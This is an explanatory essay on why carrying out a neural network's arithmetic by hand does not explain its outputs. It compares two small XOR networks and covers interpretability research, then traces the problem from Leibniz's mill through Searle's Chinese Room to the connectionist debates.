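# Why running a neural network by hand does not explain it

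## Running a small neural network by hand

An artificial neural network is a large arithmetic formula. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph or the codes for the words of a sentence. The formula multiplies and adds them in a fixed order to produce numbers that serve as a label, a forecast or the next word of a text. Most of what people now call artificial intelligence runs on formulas of this kind. They differ from ordinary engineering formulas in that a computer finds their constants by trial and correction on examples, instead of an engineer picking them. A large language model has billions of these constants.

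In hand simulation, a person with enough paper carries out every step of a network's arithmetic in order and arrives at the same output as a computer. The operator is the person, or anything else, that carries out the steps, and the trace is the complete record of the intermediate results of one run. An operator could make no mistakes and still be unable to explain why the network produced that output. This difficulty appears even in a network that takes six seconds to run. The usual comparison is the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who follows rules for Chinese symbols he cannot read.

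### Units, weights and training

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) describes the unit as the building block of a network. A unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple rule to the total. The result is the unit's activation. Each weight sets how strongly one number affects the unit that receives it. A weight of zero means the number has no effect, and a negative weight makes a positive input lower the total. With inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and a bias of 0.5, the total is 0.87.

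The simplest rule in common use is ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit". It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged, so ReLU(−3) is 0 and ReLU(0.87) is 0.87. Without a nonlinear rule like this, any number of units in a row would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

Units come in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The layers between input and output are called "hidden", which only means that their numbers are intermediate results. Training sets the weights. It starts from arbitrary values and compares the network's output on an example with the desired answer. It then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts the weight in that direction. This process repeats, often millions of times, and no one writes down what a particular weight is for at any point.

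### Two networks with the same four answers

The example network has two inputs, a and b, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). It should output 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. Logicians call this function "exclusive or", or XOR. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single perceptron, an early kind of unit, cannot compute it. A perceptron divides the plane of possible inputs with a straight line and outputs 1 on one side and 0 on the other, but no straight line separates the points (0, 1) and (1, 0) from the points (0, 0) and (1, 1).

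Two layers are enough. A well-known solution comes from the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, whose weights Cinar and Gaussier (2020), in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, reproduce for their students:

h1 = ReLU(a + b)
h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1)
output = h1 − 2·h2

An operator who runs all four cases gets this:

| a | b | h1 | h2 | output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
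| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

In the first row h2 is ReLU(−1), which is 0. That is the only place in the table where the ReLU rule changes anything.

Now a second network, with the same wiring (two inputs, two hidden units, one output) and different weights:

d1 = ReLU(a − b)
d2 = ReLU(b − a)
output = d1 + d2

| a | b | d1 | d2 | output |
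| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outputs are again 0, 1, 1, 0. They don't distinguish the two networks, so a training process that measured error only on these four cases would not favor either one.

When both inputs are 0.5, h1 in the first network is 1, h2 is 0, and the output is 1. In the second network, both differences are 0, so the output is 0. The two outputs differ by 1, which is as large as the difference between any two outputs on the original four cases. An operator who had run only those cases would have had no way to predict this.

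Someone who knows what each network does could have predicted the result. In the first network, h1 is the sum of the inputs. h2 stays at zero until the sum passes 1, then subtracts 2 from the output for every 1 that h1 adds. The output therefore rises from 0 to 1 as the sum goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 as the sum reaches 2. Two inputs of 0.5 sum to 1, so they give the peak output of 1. The second network computes how far apart the inputs a and b are. One hidden unit measures how far a exceeds b, the other measures how far b exceeds a, and at most one of them is above zero at a time. When the inputs are equal, both units are zero and so is the output.

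More testing would not necessarily have shown the operator that the two networks differ. If the operator had held b at 0 and tried a thousand values of a between 0 and 1, both networks would have returned a every time. With b held at 1, both would have returned 1 − a. The networks agree everywhere on the edge of the square whose corners are the four original cases, but disagree at every point inside it.

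The hidden layers of the two networks also preserve different information about the inputs. Jurafsky and Martin point out that in the counting network, (0, 1) and (1, 0) both produce the activations (1, 0), which makes the final step easy. Which of the two inputs was on can't be determined from those activations. In the difference network, (0, 0) and (1, 1) both produce (0, 0), while the two "yes" cases produce different activations.

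Neither network is wrong at (0.5, 0.5), because "exactly one input is on" has no settled meaning for inputs that are half on. If a and b were the probabilities of two independent events, the probability of exactly one happening would be 0.5, which neither network outputs. The four cases don't determine what the output should be at this point, so it depends on the weights, and nobody chose it.

### What an explanation lets a person do

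The trace shows how the network calculated its output, but not why that answer came out. For inputs (1, 1), the counting network computed 2 and 1, and then 2 − 2 = 0. It output zero because both inputs were on and its second hidden unit, in effect, cancels a double count. The difference network output zero for the same inputs because they were equal. Both traces are correct and complete, but working out either reason takes a step that is not part of the run.

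A usable explanation lets a person predict cases they have not computed, say what change would alter the output, or foresee a failure. An explanation can meet this definition whether or not it feels enlightening.

The input (0.5, 0.5) tests the first ability. For the second, suppose someone changes the −2 in the counting network to −1. A person who knows that this weight does the cancelling can predict that the network will now output 1 whenever at least one input is on. Similarly, removing d2 from the difference network makes it output 1 only when a is on and b is off. For failure, suppose a and b come from two sensors, a fault adds 0.3 to both readings, and a person rounds the output to the nearest whole number. The difference network's output doesn't change, because equal additions cancel in a difference. The counting network now outputs 0.6 when both inputs are off, 0.4 when exactly one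 is on and −0.6 when both are on. These round to 1, 0 and −1, so it gets all four cases wrong. A person who has been told that this network counts can foresee that before any fault occurs.

The operator could run the extra case in six seconds, but would first have to think of it, and there are infinitely many cases. The operator already has all the facts needed to explain the network. The formulas are on the page, and a line or two of school algebra turns them into "sum" and "difference". But explaining the network also takes reasoning about the rules, which the operator never has to do when applying them by hand. This reasoning is easy with six weights. For a large trained network, perhaps nobody knows how to do it.

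In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) proposed that for a person to fully understand a model, they should be able to take the inputs and weights and step through every calculation in reasonable time. He called this property simulatability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses it as a criterion, counting a model as simulatable if a person can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output. Both six-weight networks easily meet this criterion. Lipton proposed simulatability as a requirement for understanding, and the operator's surprise at (0.5, 0.5) is a reason not to treat it as sufficient.

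A second line of work, which also uses the word "simulatability", measures explanations by how well a reader can predict the model's answers. In *ConSim* (2025), the reader, either a person or a language model, gets a description of the task, then some examples with the model's answers, and finally new examples without them. The explanation's score is the share of new answers that the reader guesses correctly. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) evaluates language models' explanations of their own answers by whether a person can infer from them what the model would do with other inputs, and whether those inferences are correct. These tests come close to the first part of the definition of a usable explanation.

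There is evidence that people's feeling that they understand a model is a poor substitute for testing whether they can predict its behaviour. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested whether five explanation methods helped people make such predictions on text and tabular data. Only two clearly helped. LIME, which fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour around a single input, helped only with tables. A method based on typical examples helped only when users had to predict the effect of changing an input. Users' ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict whether it improved their guesses.

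The same gap shows up in networks of ordinary size. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that researchers can see every weight and every elementary operation of an image classifier, and yet "we cannot say how it classifies an image as a cat or a dog". Their "how" is the "why" of the counting and difference networks. The philosopher Eamon Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, says that such networks are mathematically "fully transparent", since anyone can inspect all the weights, but that in general nobody can translate the mathematics into an intelligible account of what the parts contribute.

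### How long it would take

Running a language model by hand is possible only as a thought experiment. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has roughly 124 million weights. It needs about one multiply-and-add per weight to process each token, which is a word or piece of a word. A person doing one multiply-and-add a second without stopping would take about four years to process one token. A reply of a hundred tokens would take close to four centuries, not counting the work of processing the question.

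A dense model uses every weight for every token, so running one with a trillion weights by hand would take about 32,000 years per token. Many very large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which would reduce the time, but it would still be longer than a human lifetime. These estimates also leave out some work that grows with the length of the text, which would add to the time.

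| Network | Weights | Time by hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting or difference network | 6 (biases aside) | 6 seconds |
| microgpt | 4,192 | about an hour per letter |
| GPT-2 small | about 124 million | about 4 years per token |
| Dense model of a trillion weights | 1,000,000,000,000 | about 32,000 years per token |

The rules, by contrast, stay short however large the network is. Diehl's *GPT-2 in One Function* fits the entire calculation of GPT-2 into 70 lines of code. *microgpt*, published in February 2026 by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, fits a complete GPT-style language model, including its training, into 200 lines. Karpathy remarks that "everything else is just efficiency". His model learns from 32,000 first names and makes up new ones letter by letter. It has 4,192 weights, according to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a condensed version of his guide. A patient person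 could run it by hand in about an hour for each letter, or a working day for a name of medium length.

### Short networks that are still hard to explain

These times do not seem to account for the whole difficulty. Even an operator who could take in 124 million steps at a glance might not see the reason for the answer, since the same question arises in the counting and difference networks, where there are only six weights to take in. A line of algebra answers it there, but two studies of small trained networks suggest that explaining a slightly longer network can take more than a little extra algebra.

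Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network on the same exclusive-or task, with two hidden layers of three units each. A person can run it once by hand in under twenty seconds. They then searched exhaustively for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they listed the ways of reading its units as logic gates (AND, OR and so on) that fit the activations. They found about 536 per circuit on average, or some 45,000 accounts in all, most of them incompatible with one another. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the typical number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000.

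That is at least a serious problem for anyone who wants a single true account of what the network is doing, but it matters less for a usable explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that one can take a pragmatic view and ask only that an account support prediction or control. Two accounts that predict the same outputs for every input and every change of weights are equally good for that purpose. If their predictions differ, a person can test them by running a case where they differ. The risk is stopping after testing only cases where the accounts agree, as the counting and difference networks do on their four cases. Real tasks may also allow fewer rival accounts, since the number fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once.

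The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, holds itself to a stricter standard. In its *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks published in January 2026, explaining a network means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without relying on a sample of runs. ARC tried this on networks trained to give the position of the second-largest number in a list.

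The smallest of them has 10 weights and reads two numbers, so the second largest is just the smaller one. The method worked on this network. ARC deduced from the weights that it would err about once in 13,000 tries, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating that rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The analysis also identified replacement weights that remove the errors altogether. For inputs x and y, the corrected network's two hidden units end up holding ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(y − x). This is the difference network again, and this time training alone had very nearly produced it.

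ARC could still mostly analyze a network with 32 weights that reads three numbers, though it was less sure that the analysis amounted to full understanding. The next network it studied closely has 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Simulating it by hand takes about 2,900 multiply-and-adds, or 48 minutes. ARC understood five of its sixteen hidden units, which track the largest number so far, or what the largest would be without one recent number. Using that idea, the researchers built a network by hand, with 22 hidden units, that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's units have no known counterpart in the hand-built one, and most of the eleven that ARC did not understand are so densely connected that it could not separate their roles. ARC could not use what it knew to estimate the network's accuracy adequately, and it said that even matching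 the efficiency of plain sampling would be a major research breakthrough.

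## Following rules without knowing what they do, from Leibniz to Searle (1714 to 1980)

A person could run ARC's 432-weight network by hand and still not know what most of its units do. Long before anyone trained such a network, philosophers and at least one science-fiction writer imagined people in a similar position. In their stories, someone inside a mechanism can see every step, but something is still missing. The best known of these stories is the Chinese Room, from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980).

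The thing missing in these stories, though, is nearly always a mind, whether that means thought, feeling, or the understanding of a language. The operator of a neural network instead lacks an explanation of why the network produced this output and not another. Any comparison between the stories and a network has to distinguish these two problems.

### A mill, a chess game, a stadium and a nation

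In *Monadology*, an essay he began in 1714, the German philosopher and mathematician Leibniz argued that nobody can explain perception by the shapes and motions of parts. He imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find "only parts that work upon one another", and nothing that explains a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception belongs to simple substances (things without parts), not to machines.

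Scholars disagree about how Leibniz got from the claim that we cannot explain perception in a machine to the claim that the machine does not perceive. In *Leibniz’s Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, Duncan finds two arguments in Leibniz's earlier writings. In a 1702 letter to the philosopher Pierre Bayle, Leibniz defined perceiving as representing many things in something that has no parts. A mirror represents things accurately but has parts, so it does not perceive, and neither does a brain. Duncan remarks that materialists were unlikely to accept this definition. In the *New Essays*, Leibniz argued that because nobody can conceive of sizes, shapes and motions combining to produce thought, matter does not think unless God makes it do so by a miracle. Duncan reads the mill argument of 1714 as one of this second kind.

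In the letter to Bayle, Leibniz also conceded that we can understand how a machine might produce the most wonderful things. He denied only that we could understand how it might perceive them. A visitor to a mill who sees that the millstones are too far apart can predict that the flour will be coarse. Leibniz took for granted that a machine's parts explain its output in this way, but such an explanation is hard to get from a trained network.

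In a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a program written in ordinary language for a person to carry out, and he wrote one that played chess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the operator need not know how to play chess, or even that the rules are about chess. A string such as "N–QB7", a knight's move in the notation of the time, may mean nothing to them. During the war, Turing had written programs in English for human "computers" who worked on breaking German ciphers, and they did not need to know what the programs were doing.

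Turing expected electronic computers to behave in apparently intelligent ways before long, and he did not mean the paper machine as an argument against machine intelligence. The chess game was an early trial of the idea behind his 1950 test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. The operator could produce the same moves without knowing what the rules were for. Asked why the machine had moved its knight, the operator could only point to the rules, but Turing knew what they were for because he had written them.

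The Soviet physicist Anatoly Mickevich, who wrote fiction as A. Dneprov, replaced the single operator with a crowd in his 1961 story "The Game". hardproblem.ru's *A Russian Chinese Room story antedating Searle's 1980 discussion* (2018) includes an English translation. All 1,400 delegates to a congress of young mathematicians spend about four hours of a Sunday in a stadium, passing binary numbers to one another, each following a small rule. The narrator's rule is to keep the first four digits of whatever he hears and pass them to the next team. The next day their host, Professor Zarubin, tells them that they have been acting as a Soviet computer called the Ural, and that they have translated a sentence into Russian from Portuguese, a language none of them knows. The Georgians were the memory that held the program, the Ukrainians had the rules of grammar and the Russian team had the dictionary.

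Zarubin takes this as proof that machines do not think. A delegate named Golovin objects that nobody claims a single neuron has thoughts either, and that a thought is the joint product of many neurons. Zarubin replies that the air over the stadium must then have been full of "machine superthoughts" unknown to everyone present. Golovin drops the objection and sits down. Philosophers later made much the same objection to Searle and defended it more persistently.

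A smaller incident in the story is more relevant to explanation. The translation ends in a nonsense word, "ekkedt", where it should have "effort". Zarubin says at once that somebody must have left early or broken the rules, and he is right. A bored student had walked out, and the narrator, not knowing what else to do, had given her numbers to the man on her left. Zarubin could connect the garbled word to a missing part because he had laid out the machine. The 1,400 delegates together remembered every step of the computation, but they could not have understood it from that record.

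The philosopher Ned Block aimed his version at functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. On this theory, pain is any state that certain inputs cause and that leads to certain behavior and other states. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block imagined that the government of China agrees to run a human mind for an hour. A billion citizens have two-way radios that link them to one another and to an artificial body. Satellites display a letter that represents the current state of the whole system. One citizen's entire job might be to wait until the letter is G and input 17 arrives, then send output 191 and change the letter to M. Together, a billion such rules describe some real person, so a functionalist ought to say that the system has that person's mental states, including pain.

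Block thought there was at least reason to doubt that it would feel anything. He admitted that intuitions about such cases are unreliable and looked for better grounds. Retellings, including the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, often give each citizen a telephone and have them play the part of one neuron. In Block's original, each citizen has one line of a table, which need not correspond to anything in a brain.

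Block also answered the complaint that such a system would be far too slow to count as a mind. He suggested that we might meet intelligent beings whose conversation we could follow only with time-lapse photography. If he was right, the slowness of a language model run by hand, at 32,000 years per token, is not evidence that it lacks a mind.

### The Chinese Room

Searle used as his example the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, who wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* identifies the program as SAM, the Script Applier Mechanism. People answer questions about a story using facts that are not in it, and such a program has to do the same. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. He presumably did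 not eat it, although the story does not say so. In another example, the man is very pleased with his hamburger, tips the waitress well and pays the bill, and a reader will assume that he ate it. Schank's program filled such gaps from a "script", a stored description of what people normally do in restaurants, and printed the answers that a person would be expected to give.

Searle proposed to test the theory by doing the program's work himself. He knew no Chinese, so he imagined being locked in a room with the stories written in Chinese.

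1. The people outside give him a large batch of Chinese writing. He could not tell it from Japanese, or from meaningless squiggles.
2. They give him another batch of Chinese, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those he already has. He understands the rules perfectly well, but he recognizes the symbols only by their shapes.
3. They give him one more batch, with further English rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to which shapes.

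The people outside the room call these batches, in order, a script, a story and questions. They call the symbols Searle hands back "answers" and the English rules "the program". Searle knows none of this. In time he becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

Searle also imagined the same people giving him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. Someone who reads only the answers would find the Chinese ones as good as the English ones, yet he understands the English stories and, as he put it, not a word of the Chinese.

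### What Searle was arguing against

Searle opposed what he called "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed machine literally understands the story and that the program explains how human beings understand stories. He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for testing ideas about the mind. He noted that Schank might not hold either of the strong claims.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the case against machine understanding roughly as follows:

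1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The conclusion follows if both premises hold, and the story of the room is meant to support premise 2. Searle later gave a more general argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in its 1990 wording. He argued that programs are purely formal, meaning that they concern only the shapes and order of symbols. Minds have contents, since a thought is about something. Form alone is not enough for content, so no program, by itself, is enough for a mind. Readers usually take the room as support for the claim that form is not enough.

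Searle was more cautious in arguing against the claim that the program explains human understanding. He said that the program runs in the room without any understanding, so running it cannot be sufficient for understanding. It might still be part of what happens when a person understands a story. Searle called this an empirical possibility that he had not shown to be false, but he said nobody had given the slightest reason to believe it.

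The dispute is over whether Schank's program explains how people understand stories, that is, whether a person who follows the hamburger story does something like what the program does. Searle did not ask whether anyone could explain the program's own answers, and had little reason to, because a research group had written the program on purpose.

### The replies

The reply Golovin gave Professor Zarubin is now called the systems reply. Its defenders say the man in the room is only one part of a larger system that includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. They argue that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man does not.

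Searle answered by imagining that the man memorizes the rulebook and all the symbols, does every step in his head, and works outdoors. The man now contains the whole system and still understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system doesn't understand it either. Defenders might say that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replied that the two are not remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He added that if inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would count as understanding too, because one can describe digestion as information processing.

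The memorizing answer assumes that if the man does not understand, nothing that is merely part of him can. Several critics reject this assumption. The philosopher Jack Copeland, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that modules in people's brains solve the equations needed for catching a cricket ball, though most people who catch one could not solve those equations if asked. David Cole and Ned Block argue that a man who memorized the program would not become the system. He would be closer to a case of multiple personality, with two persons in one head and neither aware of what the other knows.

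Cole takes this further in the virtual-mind reply. Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote the 1969 proof about perceptrons, had suggested something similar when Searle's paper appeared. On this view, the running program creates a new agent that understands Chinese, much as a running video game creates characters with abilities of their own. This agent is neither the man nor the room as a whole. Cole observes that Searle said very little about the conversation itself. Schank's programs answered a few questions about restaurants, but Searle wanted his conclusion to cover programs that could talk about anything. Suppose the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers will not give Searle's height or his breakfast. If those answers come from anyone who understands them, it is not Searle, so his failure to understand Chinese is poor evidence about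 whether there is such a person.

Cole also imagines a program that answers in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese and Korean answers display different memories and beliefs, and each speaker denies knowing the other's language. A single system can hardly both know Korean and not know it, so Cole concludes that any minds here would be distinct from each other and from whatever runs the program.

Margaret Boden and John Haugeland criticize the role Searle gave himself, that of the implementer, or operator. Boden says that brains make it possible for people to understand English but do not understand it themselves, so it is a category mistake to look for understanding in the man who does the brain's work. Haugeland says that Searle is asking what it would be like to carry out, consciously and by hand, the operations that make up another mind, and that we can learn nothing about that mind from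 the implementer's experience.

These replies seriously weaken the argument by showing that the operator's failure to understand Chinese does not by itself establish that nothing in the room understands it. But they give no positive reason to think that something does. Searle complained that defenders of the systems reply insist, without argument, that the system must understand. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that an understanding could exist apart from the people doing the calculating and have no effect on their consciousness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges the whole debate inconclusive.

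One of the replies that Searle discussed in 1980 comes close to describing a neural network. It imagines a program that simulates every firing of the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain, instead of using scripts about restaurants. Searle answered by imagining the man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, the junction between two neurons. He argued that the system would produce the right Chinese answers even though neither the man nor the pipes understood them.

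Schank's group knew what each part of its program was for, but somebody could copy a brain into pipes, connection by connection, without knowing what any of the connections did. There might then be nobody, inside or outside the room, who could explain an answer. Searle had no need to discuss this difference, and the pipes add little to the original room as an argument about understanding. Critics later brought artificial neural networks into the debate.

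### Three questions

People who compare a network to the Chinese Room can easily run together three questions:

- Does the operator understand Chinese?
- Does anything in the room understand Chinese?
- Does carrying out the steps tell anyone why these answers come out?

Searle said that the operator plainly does not understand, and argued from this that nothing else in the room does either. His critics mostly accept the claim about the operator and attack the inference. Searle wrote almost nothing about why the room gives the particular answers it does, and one passage suggests that he considered the question settled. In it, he responds to critics who had proposed a robot that behaves just like a person and has a computer for a brain. He argued that if the robot's behavior were "entirely accounted for" by a man inside it matching symbols according to rules, we would have no reason left to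 credit the robot with a mind.

Searle's account was enough for his purpose, because the rules and the man who follows them produce the behavior without any further mind. It is not enough for someone who wants to know why the robot turned left, or what would have made it turn right. Six multiplications and some additions account, in Searle's sense, for everything the counting network does, but its operator still could not predict the output at (0.5, 0.5).

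The difference is easier to see in a variant invented for this report, in which the operator is a native reader of Chinese. The rulebook is different too. It turns each character into a list of numbers, prescribes a very long series of multiplications and additions, and ends with a table for turning the resulting numbers back into characters. The operator reads the story of the burned hamburger and the question whether the man ate it, does the arithmetic, and gets the Chinese for "No".

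This operator understands the story, the question and the answer. If asked why the rulebook gave that answer, they would probably say that the hamburger was burned and the man stormed out. That is a good reason to think the answer is correct, but it may have nothing to do with the arithmetic that produced it.

Suppose there are two such rulebooks. The arithmetic in one amounts to checking whether the customer leaves angry, and in the other to checking whether he leaves without paying. Neither contains a description of what its arithmetic checks. Each gives the answer "No" if its check comes out positive and "Yes" otherwise.

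| Story | Did he eat the hamburger? | Anger rulebook | Payment rulebook |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is burned, and he storms out without paying | No | No | No |
| He is very pleased with it, leaves a tip and pays | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| He enjoys every bite, then slips out without paying | Yes | Yes | No |
| He eats it and pays, then quarrels with the waitress and storms out | Yes | No | Yes |

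The top two rows are Searle's own stories, and an operator who had worked through both could not tell which rulebook was in use. For the other two stories, an operator who relied on their knowledge of Chinese would expect "Yes" both times and would be wrong once with either rulebook. Understanding the language is a slight hindrance here, because it suggests a sensible reason that neither rulebook uses.

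The rulebook would be easier to understand if it stayed in Chinese throughout. If one rule were to write "No" whenever the story contains the characters for "angrily", a reader of Chinese would immediately see the point. Much of Schank's script might have been readable in the same way, since it was about things like ordering, eating and paying. The reader cannot understand the variant because the middle of the calculation consists of numbers that nobody has labeled. Anyone running a trained network finds the same kind of numbers in its hidden layers.

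Conversely, an operator who reads no Chinese can have a usable explanation of the answers. Suppose they are told that the answer comes out one way if a certain shape appears anywhere in the story, and the other way if it doesn't. They can then predict the answer for any story and say which change to the story would reverse it, though they may never learn that the shape means "angrily". They still couldn't tell which answers are wrong, because that requires understanding Chinese.

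Whether anything in the room understands Chinese is a separate question from why the room gives a particular answer. A Chinese woman who reads the hamburger story presumably understands it, but neither she nor a neuroscientist can say in any detail how her neurons produced the answer "No". An engineer can explain every digit printed by Searle's adding machine, which Searle says understands nothing. Settling whether the room understands Chinese would therefore not help researchers explain how a neural network produces its outputs.

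### What the comparison is good for

One lesson of the Chinese Room does apply to networks. To follow a rule correctly, an operator only needs to recognize the marks in front of them and take the next step. They don't need to know what the steps add up to, and they don't learn it from doing the work. The same is true of the chess player with Turing's instructions, the narrator with his four digits and anyone who runs a network on paper.

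Running a trained network by hand differs from working in Searle's original room, where only the man inside does not know what the rules do. The people outside wrote the rules and know which batch is the script and which is the story, so they could tell him why a certain symbol had to follow another. Zarubin could likewise explain the rules to his mathematicians. The network's operator can ask the people who trained it, but they did not choose its weights one by one, and they see the same unlabeled numbers. The man with the water pipes is closer to the operator's position, if whoever built the pipes merely copied them from a brain.

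Searle also meant his conclusion to hold for every possible program, however long anyone studied it. Explanation is not limited in this way. People have worked out that one small network counts its inputs and another compares them, and ARC deduced from ten weights how often a network would err. So Searle's room gives no reason to think that explaining a large network is impossible. People have to find out by trying how far they can get with a particular one.

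Searle also held that the symbols in a computer have meaning only for the people who program or use it. On that view, anyone who says that a hidden unit "holds the sum" is reading a meaning into it from outside. That may be so, but the label is still useful if it lets a person predict the network's output at (0.5, 0.5).

None of this settles whether a machine could have a mind. An operator who cannot explain a network's answer has not shown that the network fails to understand the question, and a full explanation would not show that either without further argument. Searle thought that once we can account for a robot's behavior by a formal program, we lose our reason for crediting it with a mind. But a Chinese speaker's neurons presumably produce the answer "No" in a way that can also be explained, although nobody has yet worked out how, and the explanation would not show that she had misunderstood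 the story.

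## Neural networks enter the Chinese Room debate (1986 to 1993)

Schank's program worked on items with names like ordering, eating and paying. By 1986 a rival school of AI research, connectionism, was gaining followers. Connectionists trained neural networks on examples and hoped the networks would model the mind better than hand-written programs did. Philosophers argued over whether the Chinese Room argument also applied to neural networks, and in the process worked out how a network's steps differ from those of a program like Schank's. That difference matters for what an operator can learn by carrying out the steps.

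### Meaning in patterns

In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) argued for representing each thing with a pattern over many units, with each unit taking part in the patterns of many things. The simplest scheme instead gives each thing its own unit.

In one of their examples, someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too, and a network with distributed representations makes the same adjustment automatically. In a simplified version, one unit is on for every ape, and three others are on for chimpanzees, gorillas and gibbons respectively. All four feed an output for "likes onions" through weights that start at 0. To teach the network that chimpanzees like onions, training raises the ape and chimpanzee weights to 0.5 each. The total for chimpanzees is now 1, and the total for gorillas has risen from 0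 to 0.5, though nobody taught the network anything about gorillas. Next, the network learns that gibbons don't like onions. Their total is 0.5 and should be 0, so training lowers the ape and gibbon weights by 0.25 each. The total for gorillas drops to 0.25 and the total for chimpanzees to 0.75, though more training would correct the chimpanzee total.

The ape unit's weight is now 0.25. The chimpanzees and gibbons both affected this number, but it doesn't store a fact about either, so an operator could multiply by it repeatedly without learning anything about apes. Hinton and colleagues likewise pointed out that each connection in such a network's memory helps to store many patterns, so nobody can point to where any one pattern is stored.

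Smolensky (1988) built a general claim on this in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*. He started from rules that people follow consciously, such as a country's laws. People write such rules down so that anyone can follow them and get the same result, even with little experience of the subject. Ordinary computer programs are rules of this sort, and so is the rulebook in Searle's room, which is why a man who knows no Chinese can use it.

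Smolensky doubted that fluent speech or an expert's intuition works this way. His subsymbolic hypothesis is that such skills run on a network whose exact rules apply to single units, while concepts are patterns over many units. One network he discusses turns English verbs into their past tense and represents the word "go" as a large pattern over features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". A complete and exact description of such a system is generally feasible only at the level of the units. A description in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or approximate.

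The network's rules don't specify how one pattern affects another. Smolensky wrote that these interactions "must be computed by the analyst", who can usually only approximate them. An operator running the network by hand never has to compute them. An approximation could still be a usable explanation if it lets a person predict new cases.

Smolensky compared the two levels to thermodynamics and the mechanics of molecules. Physicists have a short account of what vast numbers of molecules do, but he noted that they avoid the kind of question a network raises. If asked for the paths of twenty particles in a gas of 10,000, all with different masses and with 500,000 different forces between them, a physicist will average away the differences or recommend using a computer. Averaging would discard a network's knowledge, because that knowledge lies in the differences between the weights.

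Smolensky proposed all this as a hypothesis and thought a substantial test was probably at least ten years away. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), who opposed connectionism, had already complained in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture* that researchers explored networks by running them to see what they would do, and so had "very little idea" what the networks were good for in general.

### The gym and the luminous room

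In January 1990, *Scientific American* printed an exchange between Searle and the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who favored networks. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) imagined a gym full of men who speak only English and do the work of a network's units and connections. With suitable adjustments, the gym could answer questions in Chinese. Yet nobody in it would know a word of Chinese, and Searle said the gym as a whole had no way to learn what any word meant.

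Searle also had a shorter argument that doesn't need the gym. A machine that takes one step at a time can compute anything that a parallel machine can, so one man with a rulebook could simulate the whole network by hand, and he would not understand Chinese by doing so. Searle was right about the computing. The output of this hand simulation is the same whether a thousand people work at once or one person does their jobs in turn. Pooling everyone's numbers would not explain the output, just as it did not in Dneprov's stadium.

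Churchland and Churchland, in *Could a Machine Think?*, replied that no neuron in a brain understands English, though the whole brain does. They also thought the gym was absurdly small. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons with over a thousand connections each, so an accurate copy, with one person for each connection, would need at least 100 trillion people, the population of more than 10,000 earths. If someone built one, they said, we should assume by default that it would think.

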